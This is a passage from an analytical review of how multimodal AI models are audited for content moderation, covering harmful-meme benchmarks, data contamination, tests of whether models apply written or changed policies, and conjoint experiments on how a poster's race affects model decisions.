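| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 0.58 | 1,384 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 0.52 | 1,069 |
| MemePIVOT (trained on HarMeme) | 88.0% | 0.93 | n/a |

These accuracies overstate how well the models detect harmful memes. The reported figures imply that 124 of the memes are harmful and 230 harmless, so a system that never flagged anything would score 65%. GPT-5.5 appears to have caught 39 harmful memes and wrongly flagged 23 harmless ones, while Gemini appears to have caught 31 and wrongly flagged 19. Claude appears to have caught 92 and wrongly flagged 43, which makes it the only one of the four that would be much use as a filter on this set.

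MemePIVOT is Sharma and Patil's own model, a small classifier built on top of an existing image and text encoder. They present the comparison as evidence that dedicated meme classifiers are still worth building, so they have an interest in the result. The comparison also favours their model in two ways.

The general models' AUC figures aren't comparable with MemePIVOT's. The general models answered only 1 or 0, so their AUC is just the average of recall and the true negative rate, while MemePIVOT's is calculated from graded scores.

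The more important advantage is training. MemePIVOT learned from about 3,000 HarMeme memes how the dataset's annotators judged harm, including what they counted as partially harmful, while the general models were given only one sentence of guidance. When Sharma and Patil fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an older and smaller open model, on the same data, it reached 83.3%, better than Claude without fine-tuning. But when they trained MemePIVOT on memes about LGBTQ+ people and tested it on Hateful Memes, it got only 61.1% right, well below the 74% that Bhaskar and colleagues measured for GPT-5-mini without fine-tuning. A dedicated model is therefore probably the better choice for a platform with thousands of memes labeled under its own rules, but a poor one where the rules or the memes keep changing.

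Sharma and Patil also call large models too expensive for moderation at internet scale. Token use varied fivefold among the four models, and the most accurate one used the fewest tokens. These counts alone don't establish that the cost is too high, because that also depends on prices and on how many posts a cheaper filter could screen out first.

### Measuring what the picture adds

An auditor can test whether a model uses the picture by running the same posts through it with and without their pictures. The difference in score estimates how much the pictures contribute. Counting the individual decisions that change is also useful, because adding the pictures could correct 50 decisions and spoil 50 others, leaving accuracy unchanged.

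Many published comparisons change both the model and the input. On Hateful Memes, *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.53 for the best classifier that used only the picture or only the text, and 0.80 for a multimodal model that reasons before answering. Some of that gap must come from using the picture and caption together, but some probably comes from the stronger model.

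*MemeTAG* (2026), another paper by Sharma and Patil, shows how misleading such comparisons can be. OpenAI's o3-mini, given only a meme's text and some keyword tags, did better than Mistral Small given the picture too. GPT-4o did best with the picture, text and tags, which is better evidence that the picture helped because the comparison is within one model.

Replacing the image with a written description is a milder test. In *Bridging Modalities*, Hee, Kumaresan and Lee (2024) gave two text-only models the words of each meme and a machine-written caption of its image. The models classified 61% and 62% of 500 Hateful Memes items correctly. GPT-4o mini, given the actual images, classified about 64% of a sample from the same part of the dataset correctly, based on the recall figures in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). For small models of that generation, the image may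 have added little beyond what a one-line description provided.

A meme's text is hard to remove because it is part of the image. In Sharma and Patil's HarMeme results, an image-only classifier had almost the same AUC as a text-only one (0.83 for both), but the image-only classifier may have relied on the caption in the image. To rule this out, an auditor has to erase the words from the image. Kiela and colleagues saved their memes in a format that allows this.

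Blanking out the picture can itself cause errors. In the Omni-UBench tests described earlier, some models flagged most harmless queries once the image was blank, so a changed decision doesn't always mean the model had been using what the picture showed.

Bhaskar and colleagues instead covered small regions of the image or text one at a time and recorded which ones changed the model's decision. If none did, they interpreted this as the model relying on the meme as a whole. But the model could equally be ignoring most of the meme. In one of their examples where the decision never changed, the model had wrongly passed a hateful meme.

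The picture matters more often in some collections than in others. For 9,895 memes, Sharma and Patil had GPT-5.5 identify the smallest change that would reverse the label. Other models and then people checked its answers. The change was in the text for 76% of the memes, in the picture for 19% and in both for 5%. One harmless meme pairs the words "shoot them" with a picture of boys holding video game controllers, and replacing the controllers with real guns would make it harmful. The picture can still matter when the smallest change is in the text. A new caption would make the skunk meme harmless, for example, but its insult depends on the picture of the skunk.

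*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) tested models on 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and Weibo, with and without the surrounding post. Including the post did not consistently improve hate detection and often made models worse at identifying the type of hate, though it could improve their explanations.

### Why models get memes wrong

Two of the 2026 studies sort mistakes by cause. Chowdhury and colleagues read the explanations that four older, smaller models gave for their decisions on 500 Hateful Memes items. Bhaskar and colleagues built a new dataset, FBHM, from 500 base memes, each using one of 25 techniques such as irony or disguised slurs. They made ten versions of each meme, changing only the group it targets, and grouped the models' mistakes by similarity.

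Irony led models to miss harmful content in both studies. In Chowdhury and colleagues' study, two models read "family trip in Mexico" literally, although the picture showed a distressed immigrant family. In FBHM, GPT-5-mini often failed to flag memes that phrased an insult as a compliment.

Models also miss meanings that depend on symbols or background knowledge. Qwen3-VL, an open model, failed to recognise that a meme used the computer codes for the colours white and black to refer to racial groups. *SyRHM* (2026) gives the example of "dishwasher", a sexist term for a woman that a model may take to mean the appliance. Cui and colleagues found that most models had trouble with implicit toxicity that depends on metaphor or cultural knowledge.

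If missing knowledge causes errors, supplying it should help. Brook and Markov (2025) tested this in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write background notes on misogynous memes and gave the notes to a small classifier, whose F1 rose by up to 6 points. The notes may have contained Gemini's judgment of the meme as well as facts, so the added knowledge may not account for the whole gain.

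Another cause of error is mistaking the person in the picture for the target. *SyRHM* describes a meme that uses the face of the television host Steve Harvey, a stock reaction image, in a joke about Biden, Trump and COVID-19.

False alarms often come from single words. LLaVA and Claude 3 Haiku both flagged a neutral meme, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". In FBHM, the word "hate" next to a group's name led models to flag posts that argued against hatred. This mistake silences people defending the group.

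Distorted lettering was the largest source of false alarms in FBHM. Bhaskar and colleagues think models misread the harmless words but still recognise the group's name. However, people often use erratic capitals to mock others online, so some of these flags may be reasonable.

Some of the misses are debatable too. One of the largest groups of "hateful" memes that GPT-5-mini missed used a joke about women going shopping and buying yet another tote bag. The prompt defined hate as dehumanising speech, claims of inferiority or calls for exclusion, and many people would say the joke is none of these. The six groups of errors the researchers list for GPT-5-mini cover only about 215 of its roughly 1,870 mistakes, so they are better treated as examples than as a breakdown.

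A model can also label a meme correctly but explain the label wrongly, an error that accuracy doesn't measure. GPT-4o mini rightly flagged a racist meme, but its explanation identified a harmless phrase as the problem and left out the hateful one. LLaVA's explanation for another correct decision quoted a caption that wasn't there.

### Have the models seen the memes before?

The Hateful Memes dataset has been public since 2020, and all its labels are now available. A model trained on the memes and their labels could repeat the labels without understanding the memes. This problem, known as contamination, would inflate scores on old test sets.

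Models score much lower on fresh memes. The table gives macro-F1 on FBHM, Hateful Memes and MAMI (a 2022 set of misogynous memes).

| Macro-F1 | MAMI | Hateful Memes | FBHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on Hateful Memes | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

Flipping a coin would give about 0.49 on FBHM. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the models had learned shortcuts specific to the older datasets. That may be partly true, but FBHM is also harder by design, because its makers chose techniques that models were known to handle badly. The drop from 0.74 to 0.50 therefore combines the effect of harder memes with any effect of contamination.

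The last two rows give a rough idea of how much exposure to a dataset helps. Training Qwen3-VL on 8,500 labelled memes from the Hateful Memes dataset raised its score on that dataset by about 6 points but did not improve its FBHM score. Memorising the test memes themselves could help more, but probably not enough to explain a 24-point drop.

The researchers also adjusted Qwen3-VL's internal activations using 500 FBHM memes, made from just 50 base memes, and its score on the rest rose from 0.46 to 0.73. The model evidently already had much of the ability it needed but had not learned what FBHM's makers counted as hateful.

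The HarMeme retest is also evidence that any prior exposure to the answers didn't help the models much. Those memes have been public since 2021, yet GPT-5.5 and Gemini missed most of the harmful ones.

A cleaner test would use new harmless versions of old harmful memes, written to be equally difficult to classify. A model that had memorised the originals without understanding them would tend to repeat the old label instead of changing its answer.

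More ordinary test-set leaks have affected small trained classifiers. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) reports that Harm-P, a companion to HarMeme about US politics, had many duplicate memes across its training and test sets, which some earlier studies had overlooked. Two published detectors also did worse than before when the researchers chose the final version of each using separate validation data instead of test-set scores.

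## Tests of whether models apply the written policy

A model can label a post correctly without applying the platform's rule. Suppose a policy bans graphic injuries except in medical posts. A model that flags every picture of blood will catch most of the banned posts but also flag medical posts that the policy allows. It will still score well on a test set with few medical posts.

Scoring each rule separately can still make a model that ignores the rules look passable. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) illustrates this with a toy example. In a similar example, a model checks three posts against two rules and always answers "unsafe". One post breaks both rules, one breaks only the first and one breaks only the second. The model gets two of the three posts right under each rule, but it gets both answers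 right for only one post.

Asking a model for its reasons helps a little in testing whether it applied the policy. *ICM-Assistant* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes verdicts that break the rule from verdicts that follow it but have a wrong or incomplete explanation. In one example, two models correctly flagged a photograph of fruit as sexual. The older model's explanation was that the cut oranges and the cherry added surprise, while the explanation from the researchers' own model was that the orange slices resembled breasts.

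Wu and colleagues wrote two sets of rules for pictures shown to children under 13. One restricts clothing and bare skin, and the other allows any clothing but bans sexualised poses. Training the open model LLaVA-1.5 on examples raised its accuracy from 79% to 99% under the first set and from 68% to 97% under the second. But they trained a separate model for each set, so neither model had to read an unfamiliar rule and apply it. Each model gave its label before its explanation, so the explanation may be a rationalisation.

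### How RuleSafe-VL breaks down a decision

A more direct approach is to test the steps between the policy and the verdict. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 186 statements about nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury from the public rules of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. It merged them into 24 and split those into 93 "atomic rules", each the smallest condition that a reviewer can check separately. Some rules concern what the post shows or says, others its setting or audience, and others its purpose.

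They then labelled 92 relations between these rules, of four types:

- Override (31 relations): one rule cancels another's effect, as when a ban on violent content has an exception for posts that condemn the violence.
- Threshold (24): one rule makes another stricter or looser.
- Gating (13): one rule applies only if another condition holds, such as a ban on violent footage that covers only posts praising the violence.
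- Independent (24): both rules are relevant, but neither affects the other.

The test set has 2,166 cases, each pairing an image with a text. In 918 of them, the post contains enough information for a verdict. The other 1,248 are "underdetermined", meaning a missing fact could change the verdict.

An invented post, a photograph of a deep cut on an arm captioned "Day three", illustrates what the four tasks require. A simplified policy bans graphic injuries, exempts posts that explain medical treatment, and allows only minor injuries in content aimed at children.

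In Task 1, the model has to identify which atomic rules the post satisfies. The photograph shows a graphic injury, so the rule on graphic injury is active. Nothing in the post indicates a medical purpose or a child audience, so the rules on those are inactive.

In Task 2, the model sees only the policy and its atomic rules, not the photograph, and has to identify how the rules affect each other. The medical exemption overrides the ban, and a child audience lowers the threshold for what counts as too graphic.

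Task 3 asks whether the post contains enough information for a verdict. It doesn't, because a medical purpose would reverse the outcome.

In Task 4, the model receives the missing facts and must give the verdict. For a general audience, the photograph complies if its purpose is medical and breaks the policy if it has no stated purpose. RuleSafe-VL varies the audience (general or child-oriented) and the purpose (none, medical, educational or public safety). It doesn't include news reporting, a purpose that can also change how a platform treats a graphic photograph.

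Lu and colleagues score Task 4 with macro-F1, which treats each verdict separately, and context-pair accuracy, which counts a case as correct only if the model gets every version of it right. A model that banned the arm photograph in both versions would get half the verdicts right but score zero on context-pair accuracy.

### What the ten models got right

The table gives scores out of 100. Tasks 1 to 3 use macro-F1. Two trained experts who labelled 450 cases provide the human comparison.

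| | Task 1: active rules | Task 2: relations | Task 3: enough information | Task 4: context pairs | Task 4: verdict (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 55.5 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.6 | 28.5 | 62.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 34.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.6 | 19.8 | 47.0 | 2.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 6.0 | 38.7 |
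| Qwen3-VL-4B | 59.8 | 35.2 | 64.5 | 33.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0 | 37.1 | 59.2 | 35.4 | 63.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.4 | 34.3 | 60.1 | 23.0 | 53.7 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | n/a | 6.6 | 45.6 | n/a | n/a |
| LLaVAGuard-7B | 55.9 | 4.7 | 48.7 | 13.8 | 49.6 |
| Human experts | 91.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 84.2 | 91.5 |

In Task 1, models recognised what a post showed better than why someone had posted it. The guard model LLaVAGuard scored highest on content rules (83.7) but only 35.9 on rules about purpose. Part of this gap may come from the prompt's instruction to mark a rule as active if the post was "relevant to" its conditions, whereas the experts who set the reference labels required direct evidence that the condition held. Under the looser wording, a model could reasonably mark the medical exemption as active for any post showing a wound.

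The context-pair scores are the most informative for moderation. The Task 4 figures fit a test in which each pair has one permitted version and one forbidden version. If so, Claude gave both versions the same verdict about 65% of the time, and when its verdicts differed, they were almost always the right way round. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did nearly the same. These models apparently understood what the supplied facts implied when they used them, but they usually gave both versions the same verdict.

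Most of the open models tended to answer "forbidden" even when the policy permitted the content. InternVL classified 99.5% of the forbidden versions correctly but only 22% of the permitted ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the figures were 100% and 2%. On a platform, models like these would remove first-aid lessons and safety warnings along with the material the policy is meant to stop.

The leading models were more balanced but still weak on exceptions. Their accuracy was 43% to 54% for medical purposes and 38% to 52% for public safety. The medical figures are rough, because only 37 of the roughly 2,200 contexts that Lu and colleagues wrote have a medical purpose. Small differences between models are also uncertain. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 270 context pairs, and Qwen3-VL-8B led Claude by two pairs.

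### Cases that a model should pass to a person

Most audits require the model to choose between harmful and harmless. A platform can also send the post to a human reviewer, who can look for the missing fact. Task 3 tests whether a model can tell when that is necessary. Judging by the scores, the test had equal numbers of clear and underdetermined cases, so random guessing would score about 50. GPT-5.4 scored barely higher.

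The average score hides opposite mistakes. This table averages each model's recall over the three policy areas.

| | Clear cases recognised | Underdetermined cases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 91% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53% | 78% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36% | 91% |

Gemini would have decided 92% of the cases that needed more information. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling models not to choose "underdetermined" just because some information could theoretically be missing. The leading models may have applied that rule more strictly than the experts did. A platform could probably get models to defer more often by rewording the prompt, but Lu and colleagues didn't test how many of the extra deferrals would be justified.

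Deferring too often gives reviewers unnecessary work. If 5% of 10,000 posts were underdetermined and Qwen3-VL-4B, which had the best Task 3 score, performed as it did in the test, it would send about 4,900 posts to reviewers, and only about 390 of those would need a person. Ordinary posts are probably easier than the clear cases in RuleSafe-VL, so the actual queue might be much shorter, but a deferral system needs testing at realistic rates of underdetermined posts before a platform relies on it.

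Giving the models the atomic rules and their relations changed Task 3 scores by between −3.8 and +5.5 points. Asking them to consider the conditions separately helped even less. (Auditors have separately tested more detailed policies on Bluesky posts and definitions of reclaimed slurs in prompts.)

Several models scored higher with the text alone than with the text and picture together. GPT-5.4's score rose from 51.7 to 68.0 when the researchers removed the picture. Removing the picture can also change the correct answer, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the picture confused the model. In 29% of cases, the experts judged that the text or the picture alone was enough for a verdict but that the two together were not.

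### Objections to RuleSafe-VL

Lu and colleagues conclude that working out the relations between rules is the main bottleneck, but their own results give reason to doubt this. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.1 on relations, compared with 64.8 for Gemini, yet it did better on context pairs. That would be surprising if identifying relations were essential to reaching the right verdict.

Task 2 may partly test formal parsing. It covers only 24 policy statements, and its instructions confusingly define a relation as one rule affecting another, then list "independent" as a relation in which neither rule affects the other. A sensible reader might leave independent pairs out, and six of the ten models scored zero on them. Since macro-F1 weights the four relation types equally, those models lost up to a quarter of the total score. Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 71.7 on overrides, which cover most of the exceptions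 that moderators have to apply.

The two guard models differ because they also scored zero on overrides and thresholds. Lu and colleagues counted only answers in a valid format, so bad formatting doesn't explain the zeros. But the developers trained these models to judge content, so listing pairs of rules is an unfamiliar task. LLaVAGuard's 13.8 on context pairs is better evidence that it would misapply a policy.

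Models also helped to produce the reference labels. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each judged every case twice. Human experts reviewed the 1,161 cases with any disagreement and changed some part of the label in 440. They audited only 300 of the roughly 1,100 cases on which all four judgments agreed, so mistakes that the two models share could remain in the rest. Such mistakes would tend to raise GPT's and Claude's scores, so they can't explain why those scores are low.

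Platforms publish only part of their rules, and RuleSafe-VL omits any rule that depends on account history or private risk signals. It also merges similar rules from different platforms. A high score therefore wouldn't show that a model enforces TikTok's or Meta's policy correctly. Low scores are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the prompt contains the whole policy the model has to apply.

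### Changing the criterion

Another way to test rule-following is to keep the post fixed and change the rule. Zhang and colleagues did this with text from four existing datasets and three criteria. The appearance criterion covers explicit or offensive wording, the intention criterion covers the author's harmful aims, and the demonstration criterion covers usable instructions or details that someone could imitate. Each model judged every text under one criterion at a time.

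The datasets had no separate labels for these criteria, so GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the criteria, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. For example, a text breaks the intention criterion if

f₂ > 3, f₃ > 3 and f₃ − f₆ > 2,

where f₂ is how far the text concerns a harmful theme, f₃ is how far the author approves of or encourages the harm, and f₆ is how neutral the author's stance is. The last condition protects people who quote or report something harmful.

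To check the labels produced by the formulas, five people labelled 200 of the texts. Their majority vote agreed with the formulas on 82% of texts for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. The formulas' labels therefore contain errors, but they are accurate enough to detect large failures.

The models failed most clearly on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. The four models were 90% to 94% accurate on the dataset's original labels. But when the intention and demonstration criteria called for different verdicts on a text, they got both right only 6% to 17% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Llama 3.1, for instance, flagged "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" under both criteria, although the question contains no instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to make the opposite mistake, flagging only 16% of the texts that broke the intention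 criterion.

Models seemed better at separating wording from intention. On Civil Comments, a set of public comments, GPT-5.2 judged both correctly for 74% of the texts on which the two criteria gave different verdicts, but for only 46% of those on which they gave the same verdict. When judging wording, the models flagged too many mild words, and when judging intention, they often missed hostility. A model with both tendencies will classify a rude but harmless comment correctly on both criteria even if it has hardly considered them. Auditors therefore need to test texts on which the criteria agree as well as texts on which they differ.

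### Changing the whole policy

This test is harder for guard models when a platform replaces the policy their developers trained them on. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) labelled the same images under five policies, from one that allowed everything to one that banned even a kiss. They also used an image editor to make a harmless version of each harmful image, for example by turning a weapon into a camera.

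QwenGuard-7B, a guard model that other researchers trained, scored 84.6 on its developers' test but 32.8 across the five policies. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, scored 57.1 on the developers' test and 48.7 across the policies. Under a policy that explicitly allowed historical displays of guns, QwenGuard still flagged an image of a revolver in a museum-like display. SafeGuard-VL, which Piao and colleagues trained on the same data by rewarding correct verdicts, allowed the image. It scored 45.6 across the five policies, higher than QwenGuard but lower than the general model.

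Their most dramatic result is less convincing. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the policy that allowed everything, it scored 100 on that policy and 0 on the other four. Every training label was "safe", so the model learned to output "safe" every time. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised its score on that policy from 70 to 84 and changed its scores on the other four by no more than 7 points, with some increasing. Training on one policy can clearly make a model less able to apply others, but how much depends on the policy and the training method.

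In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) cite this work and train a guard that checks content against whatever rules the user supplies. Their test has 500 examples of each of four situations. The table compares the accuracy of a general model with that of SingGuard when it reasons through each rule.

| | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Normally unsafe, banned by a new rule | 52% | 76% |
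| Normally safe, still allowed | 94% | 92% |
| Normally unsafe, now allowed | 74% | 72% |
| Normally safe, now banned | 38% | 57% |

SingGuard is much better at enforcing new bans but no better at allowing content after a ban is removed. The test also favors SingGuard, because its developers trained it on similar rule changes and used models to write and check the new rules. GuardReasoner-VL, an older guard, averaged 61% accuracy, slightly below the general model's 65%. SingGuard averaged 72% when it answered immediately, which took 0.4 seconds per example, and 74% when it reasoned through every rule, which took about 7 seconds.

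PolicyShiftBench, from *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is probably the strongest test of how models handle changed policies on images. It has 2,000 examples but only 265 images, nearly all of which are acceptable under some policies and not under others. A policy for medical education might allow nudity that a family platform bans. Besides accuracy, *PolicyShiftGuard* reports a Policy Shift Score, which rewards a model only for correctly changing its verdict on the same image.

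People were 89% accurate. Gemini 3 Flash was 74% accurate, with a Policy Shift Score of 51. GPT-5.4 was 68% accurate, with a score of 46, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 57% accurate, with a score of 19. Six existing guard models had Policy Shift Scores from 1.6 (Llama Guard 4) to 11 and were close to 50% accurate, so they were mostly ignoring the policy.

Song and colleagues trained their own guard, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, on pairs of policies that required opposite verdicts on the same image, and it scored 72. It was 86% accurate on policies related to those in its training but 70% accurate on held-out policies, where Gemini 3 Flash reached 78%. PolicyShiftGuard still had the higher Policy Shift Score on the held-out policies, 70 against 56, so it responded more to a change of rules than Gemini did but made more mistakes overall.

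## Experiments that vary who posts and who is pictured

An auditor can test whether a model treats people differently by keeping the policy and the words of a post fixed and changing only the author. Real posts rarely allow this comparison. People in different groups write about different things in different ways, so a gap in removal rates could come from the model or from differences between the posts.

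In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson (2025) showed simulated posts to GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and several open models, and compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people in the United States. In a follow-up, *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), he gave the pairs of posts those people had judged to models that reason before answering.

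### How the simulated posts work

Both studies are conjoint experiments, so the features of each post vary at random. Each post is an image that looks like a screenshot from X.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Slur | None, a generic insult, a sexist slur, a homophobic slur, a racist slur, a reclaimed spelling of the racist slur, or a slur against white people |
| Cursing | A swear word or none |
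| Topic | Sports, politics, entertainment, work or everyday life, with ten texts for each |
| Author | Black woman, Black man, white woman, white man or anonymous, with ten profiles for each |
| Reply | None, one that agrees or one that disagrees |
| Likes | 0 to 5, or 25 to 50 |

Counting every text and profile separately gives 7 × 2 × 50 × 50 × 3 × 2 = 210,000 possible posts.

GPT-4 drafted the 50 texts, leaving gaps for the slur and the swear word. Every text had to make sense with any of the slurs so that Davidson could combine all the features without excluding impossible combinations.

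The profiles signaled race and gender through a first name, a username and a face. Davidson took the names that people in an earlier survey had most strongly associated with each group, and the faces came from an image generator. He used each face with only one name, because participants might have noticed a repeat. Anonymous authors had a two-character name and Twitter's old default picture.

Davidson had fewer suitable faces of Black women, so he accepted images that were less certain to look like Black women. This may have led him to slightly underestimate any effect for that group.

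The human participants saw two posts at a time, along with a short policy on hateful conduct from X, and chose the post more likely to violate it. The policy bans attacks on people because of their race, gender, sexual orientation and similar characteristics. It doesn't mention swearing or reclaimed slurs, or specify whether the author's identity matters.

The reasoning models in the follow-up were given the same pairs and policy, but the question was slightly different because they had to choose which post a platform should prioritise for manual review. They had to answer with a single letter and never refuse. Most people would probably pick the same post for either question, but a moderator might send an ambiguous post to review ahead of an obvious violation. Some differences between people and these models could therefore come from the wording.

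### Measuring the effect of one feature

The usual result of a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It measures how much the chance of being chosen changes, on average, when one feature of a post changes from a reference version t₀ to another version t₁:

AMCE(t₁, t₀) = E[Y(t₁, A, B) − Y(t₀, A, B)]

Y is 1 if the person or model chooses this post as the more likely violation and 0 if they choose the other. A stands for all the other features of the post, B for the post shown next to it, and E for the average over the random combinations of A and B. A post can have only one version of a feature, but because that version is assigned at random, an auditor can estimate the AMCE as the share of posts with t₁ that were chosen minus the share of posts with t₀ that were chosen.

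Here is an invented audit with only three kinds of post and two kinds of author. Each combination appears 1,000 times, and the table gives the percentage of times the model chose it.

| Invented example | White author | Black author | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slur | 22% | 26% | +4 |
| Sexist slur | 66% | 70% | +4 |
| Reclaimed slur | 68% | 48% | −20 |
| Average | 52% | 48% | −4 |

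Averaged over both kinds of author, the model chose posts with the reclaimed slur 58% of the time and posts with no slur 24% of the time. The AMCE of the reclaimed slur is therefore 34 percentage points.

The AMCE of having a Black author instead of a white one is −4 points, which makes the model look slightly lenient towards Black authors. However, the model was harsher on Black authors for two of the three kinds of post. The average hides this because the model was lenient enough towards Black authors who used the reclaimed slur to outweigh the other two effects. An audit of author identity should therefore report the effect separately for each kind of slur.

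Splitting the results this way takes a lot of data. Even with 1,000 posts per combination, the margin of error on each of those 4-point gaps is about 4 points. Davidson calculated that he needed at least 1,826 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the effects he was looking for, including cases where one feature of a post changes the effect of another.

An AMCE also depends on the mix of posts in the experiment. Six-sevenths of Davidson's 210,000 possible posts contain a slur or an insult, and half contain a swear word. Both are much rarer in ordinary feeds. Suppose 98% of the posts in the invented audit had no slur, the other two kinds made up 1% each, and the difference in each row stayed the same. The average effect of a Black author would then change from −4 points to nearly +4.

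Another problem with making the model choose between two posts is that its choice doesn't show whether it would remove either of them. It has to pick one even when both are harmless, and leave one up even when both are hateful. Two models could make identical choices even if one would remove half the posts and the other almost none, so the experiment can't measure the false positive rate or recall.

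Forced choice can also make a small bias look large. If a model estimated a 2% chance of a violation for a white author's harmless post and 3% for a Black author's identical one, it could choose the Black author's post every time. Yet a platform that removed only posts rated above 50% would leave both up. Forced choice is useful for finding biases, but an auditor also needs the model's verdicts on individual posts to learn how many people a bias would affect.

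### How the models compared with people

Davidson found that the larger, more advanced models could take context into account and that their decisions aligned closely with the human judgments. Demographic and lexical biases were still widespread, particularly in the smaller models. A lexical bias is a reaction to a word itself, regardless of why the author used it. This matters for platforms because small models are cheaper to run on every post.

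The swear word is a good test of lexical bias. Swearing might reasonably make an attack on a protected group seem more hostile, but the policy gives no reason to treat swearing about a sports result as hate speech. A model that tends to flag the post with the swear word when neither post contains a slur is applying a rule that isn't in the policy.

The effects of race are harder to interpret. In *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, a preprint about GPT-4o alone, Davidson (2024) found that the model considered the race of a post's author when deciding whether racist language or a reclaimed slur broke the policy. It used context much as people did. Another version of the paper reports that GPT-4o's agreement with people was particularly clear in how it applied norms about who may use reclaimed slurs.

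Agreement with people does not prove that a model is fair, because the participants may have had biases too. If they and the model were both harsher on ordinary posts by Black men, the model would score well for alignment. The participants were adults under 66 who lived in the United States, did paid studies on the website Prolific, and had agreed to see sensitive material. Davidson recruited extra Black and LGBT+ participants, so the sample is better than most for judging slurs, but it can't represent norms in other countries.

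Prompts can change how much context affects the decision. In the 2024 preprint, extra instructions made GPT-4o more sensitive to context, though some demographic bias persisted. The later study of more models found that prompting could amplify context sensitivity but not eliminate it. So a platform that wants its moderation to ignore the author's race can't rely on a prompt. Cropping out the profile picture and name before giving the post to the model would be more dependable, though the text may still contain hints, such as dialect or a reference to the author's background.

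Davidson also tested how much of the effect came from the face and how much from the name. Davidson's published code in *multimodal-llms-for-content-moderation-replication* produces one set of posts without faces and another without names. According to the preprint, GPT-4o's decisions varied significantly less with context when it had only one of the two cues. The later study found that some models were especially responsive to visual cues. An audit that signals race only through names could therefore underestimate how much a model's decisions will vary when it also sees profile pictures.

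Davidson argues that the greater variation with both cues supports multimodal moderation because it allows more nuanced decisions. This is reasonable if the race of the person posting should affect the decision, but otherwise the same result supports giving the model less information.

### Pairs that take longer to judge

In the follow-up, Davidson tested whether models write longer reasoning for the choices that people find difficult. He compared six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, with the same 1,854 people. He measured how long the people took to choose and how much reasoning the models wrote before answering.

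A pair is harder when both posts are equally offensive. People took 31% longer on these pairs than on the others, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning.

For individual decisions, the correlation between how long people took and the length of a model's reasoning was only 0.15 to 0.19. Reasoning length therefore accounted for about 2% to 4% of the variation in people's times, which makes it a poor guide to how long a particular person would take over one pair. When Davidson grouped the pairs by the types of offensive language they contained and averaged within each group, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging removes much of the noise that slow readers and interruptions add to individual times. The same kinds of comparison were evidently difficult for both models and people.

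Davidson suggests that platforms could use reasoning traces to decide which cases to prioritise. This might work, but his experiment doesn't test it directly. Choosing between two posts that both contain the racist slur is difficult, yet a moderator who saw either post alone might easily judge it a violation. A platform would need to know whether reasoning gets longer on single posts that trained reviewers disagree about. Davidson also set o3 and Gemini to their maximum reasoning effort, and a lower setting might shorten the reasoning most on hard cases.

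He also examined summaries of Gemini's reasoning and found that they mentioned secondary factors more often when the two posts were equally offensive. Such pairs deserve particular attention in an audit for demographic bias, because a model with no strong reason to choose either post may be more easily swayed by who wrote them. Race may have influenced the choice even if the summary doesn't mention it.

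### Race given as a word or as a face

*Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements* (Kamruzzaman and Kim) compared written labels such as "Black woman" with photographs of faces. It tested four open models of modest size: Gemma 3, LLaVA, Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL. The photographs showed 300 people with neutral expressions, with 50 men and 50 women from each of the Asian, Black and white groups. The models rated 1,500 comments for offensiveness and another 1,500 for politeness, on five-point scales.

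Written labels produced much larger differences than faces, though faces still produced some. Models were more likely to answer "very offensive" or "not polite at all" when the label was "Black", and Gemma's differences were especially large. They gave milder ratings when the label was "Asian".

The label or photograph in Kamruzzaman and Kim's prompts identified an imagined reader, not the comment's author, although they describe the comments as attributed to Black personas. A typical prompt was "How would a White man rate the politeness of the following", followed by the comment. The results therefore don't show that the models judged Black authors more harshly. A model that answered "very offensive" for a Black reader was predicting that Black people would object more to the comment. That prediction may be a stereotype, but it wouldn't necessarily get a Black author's post removed.

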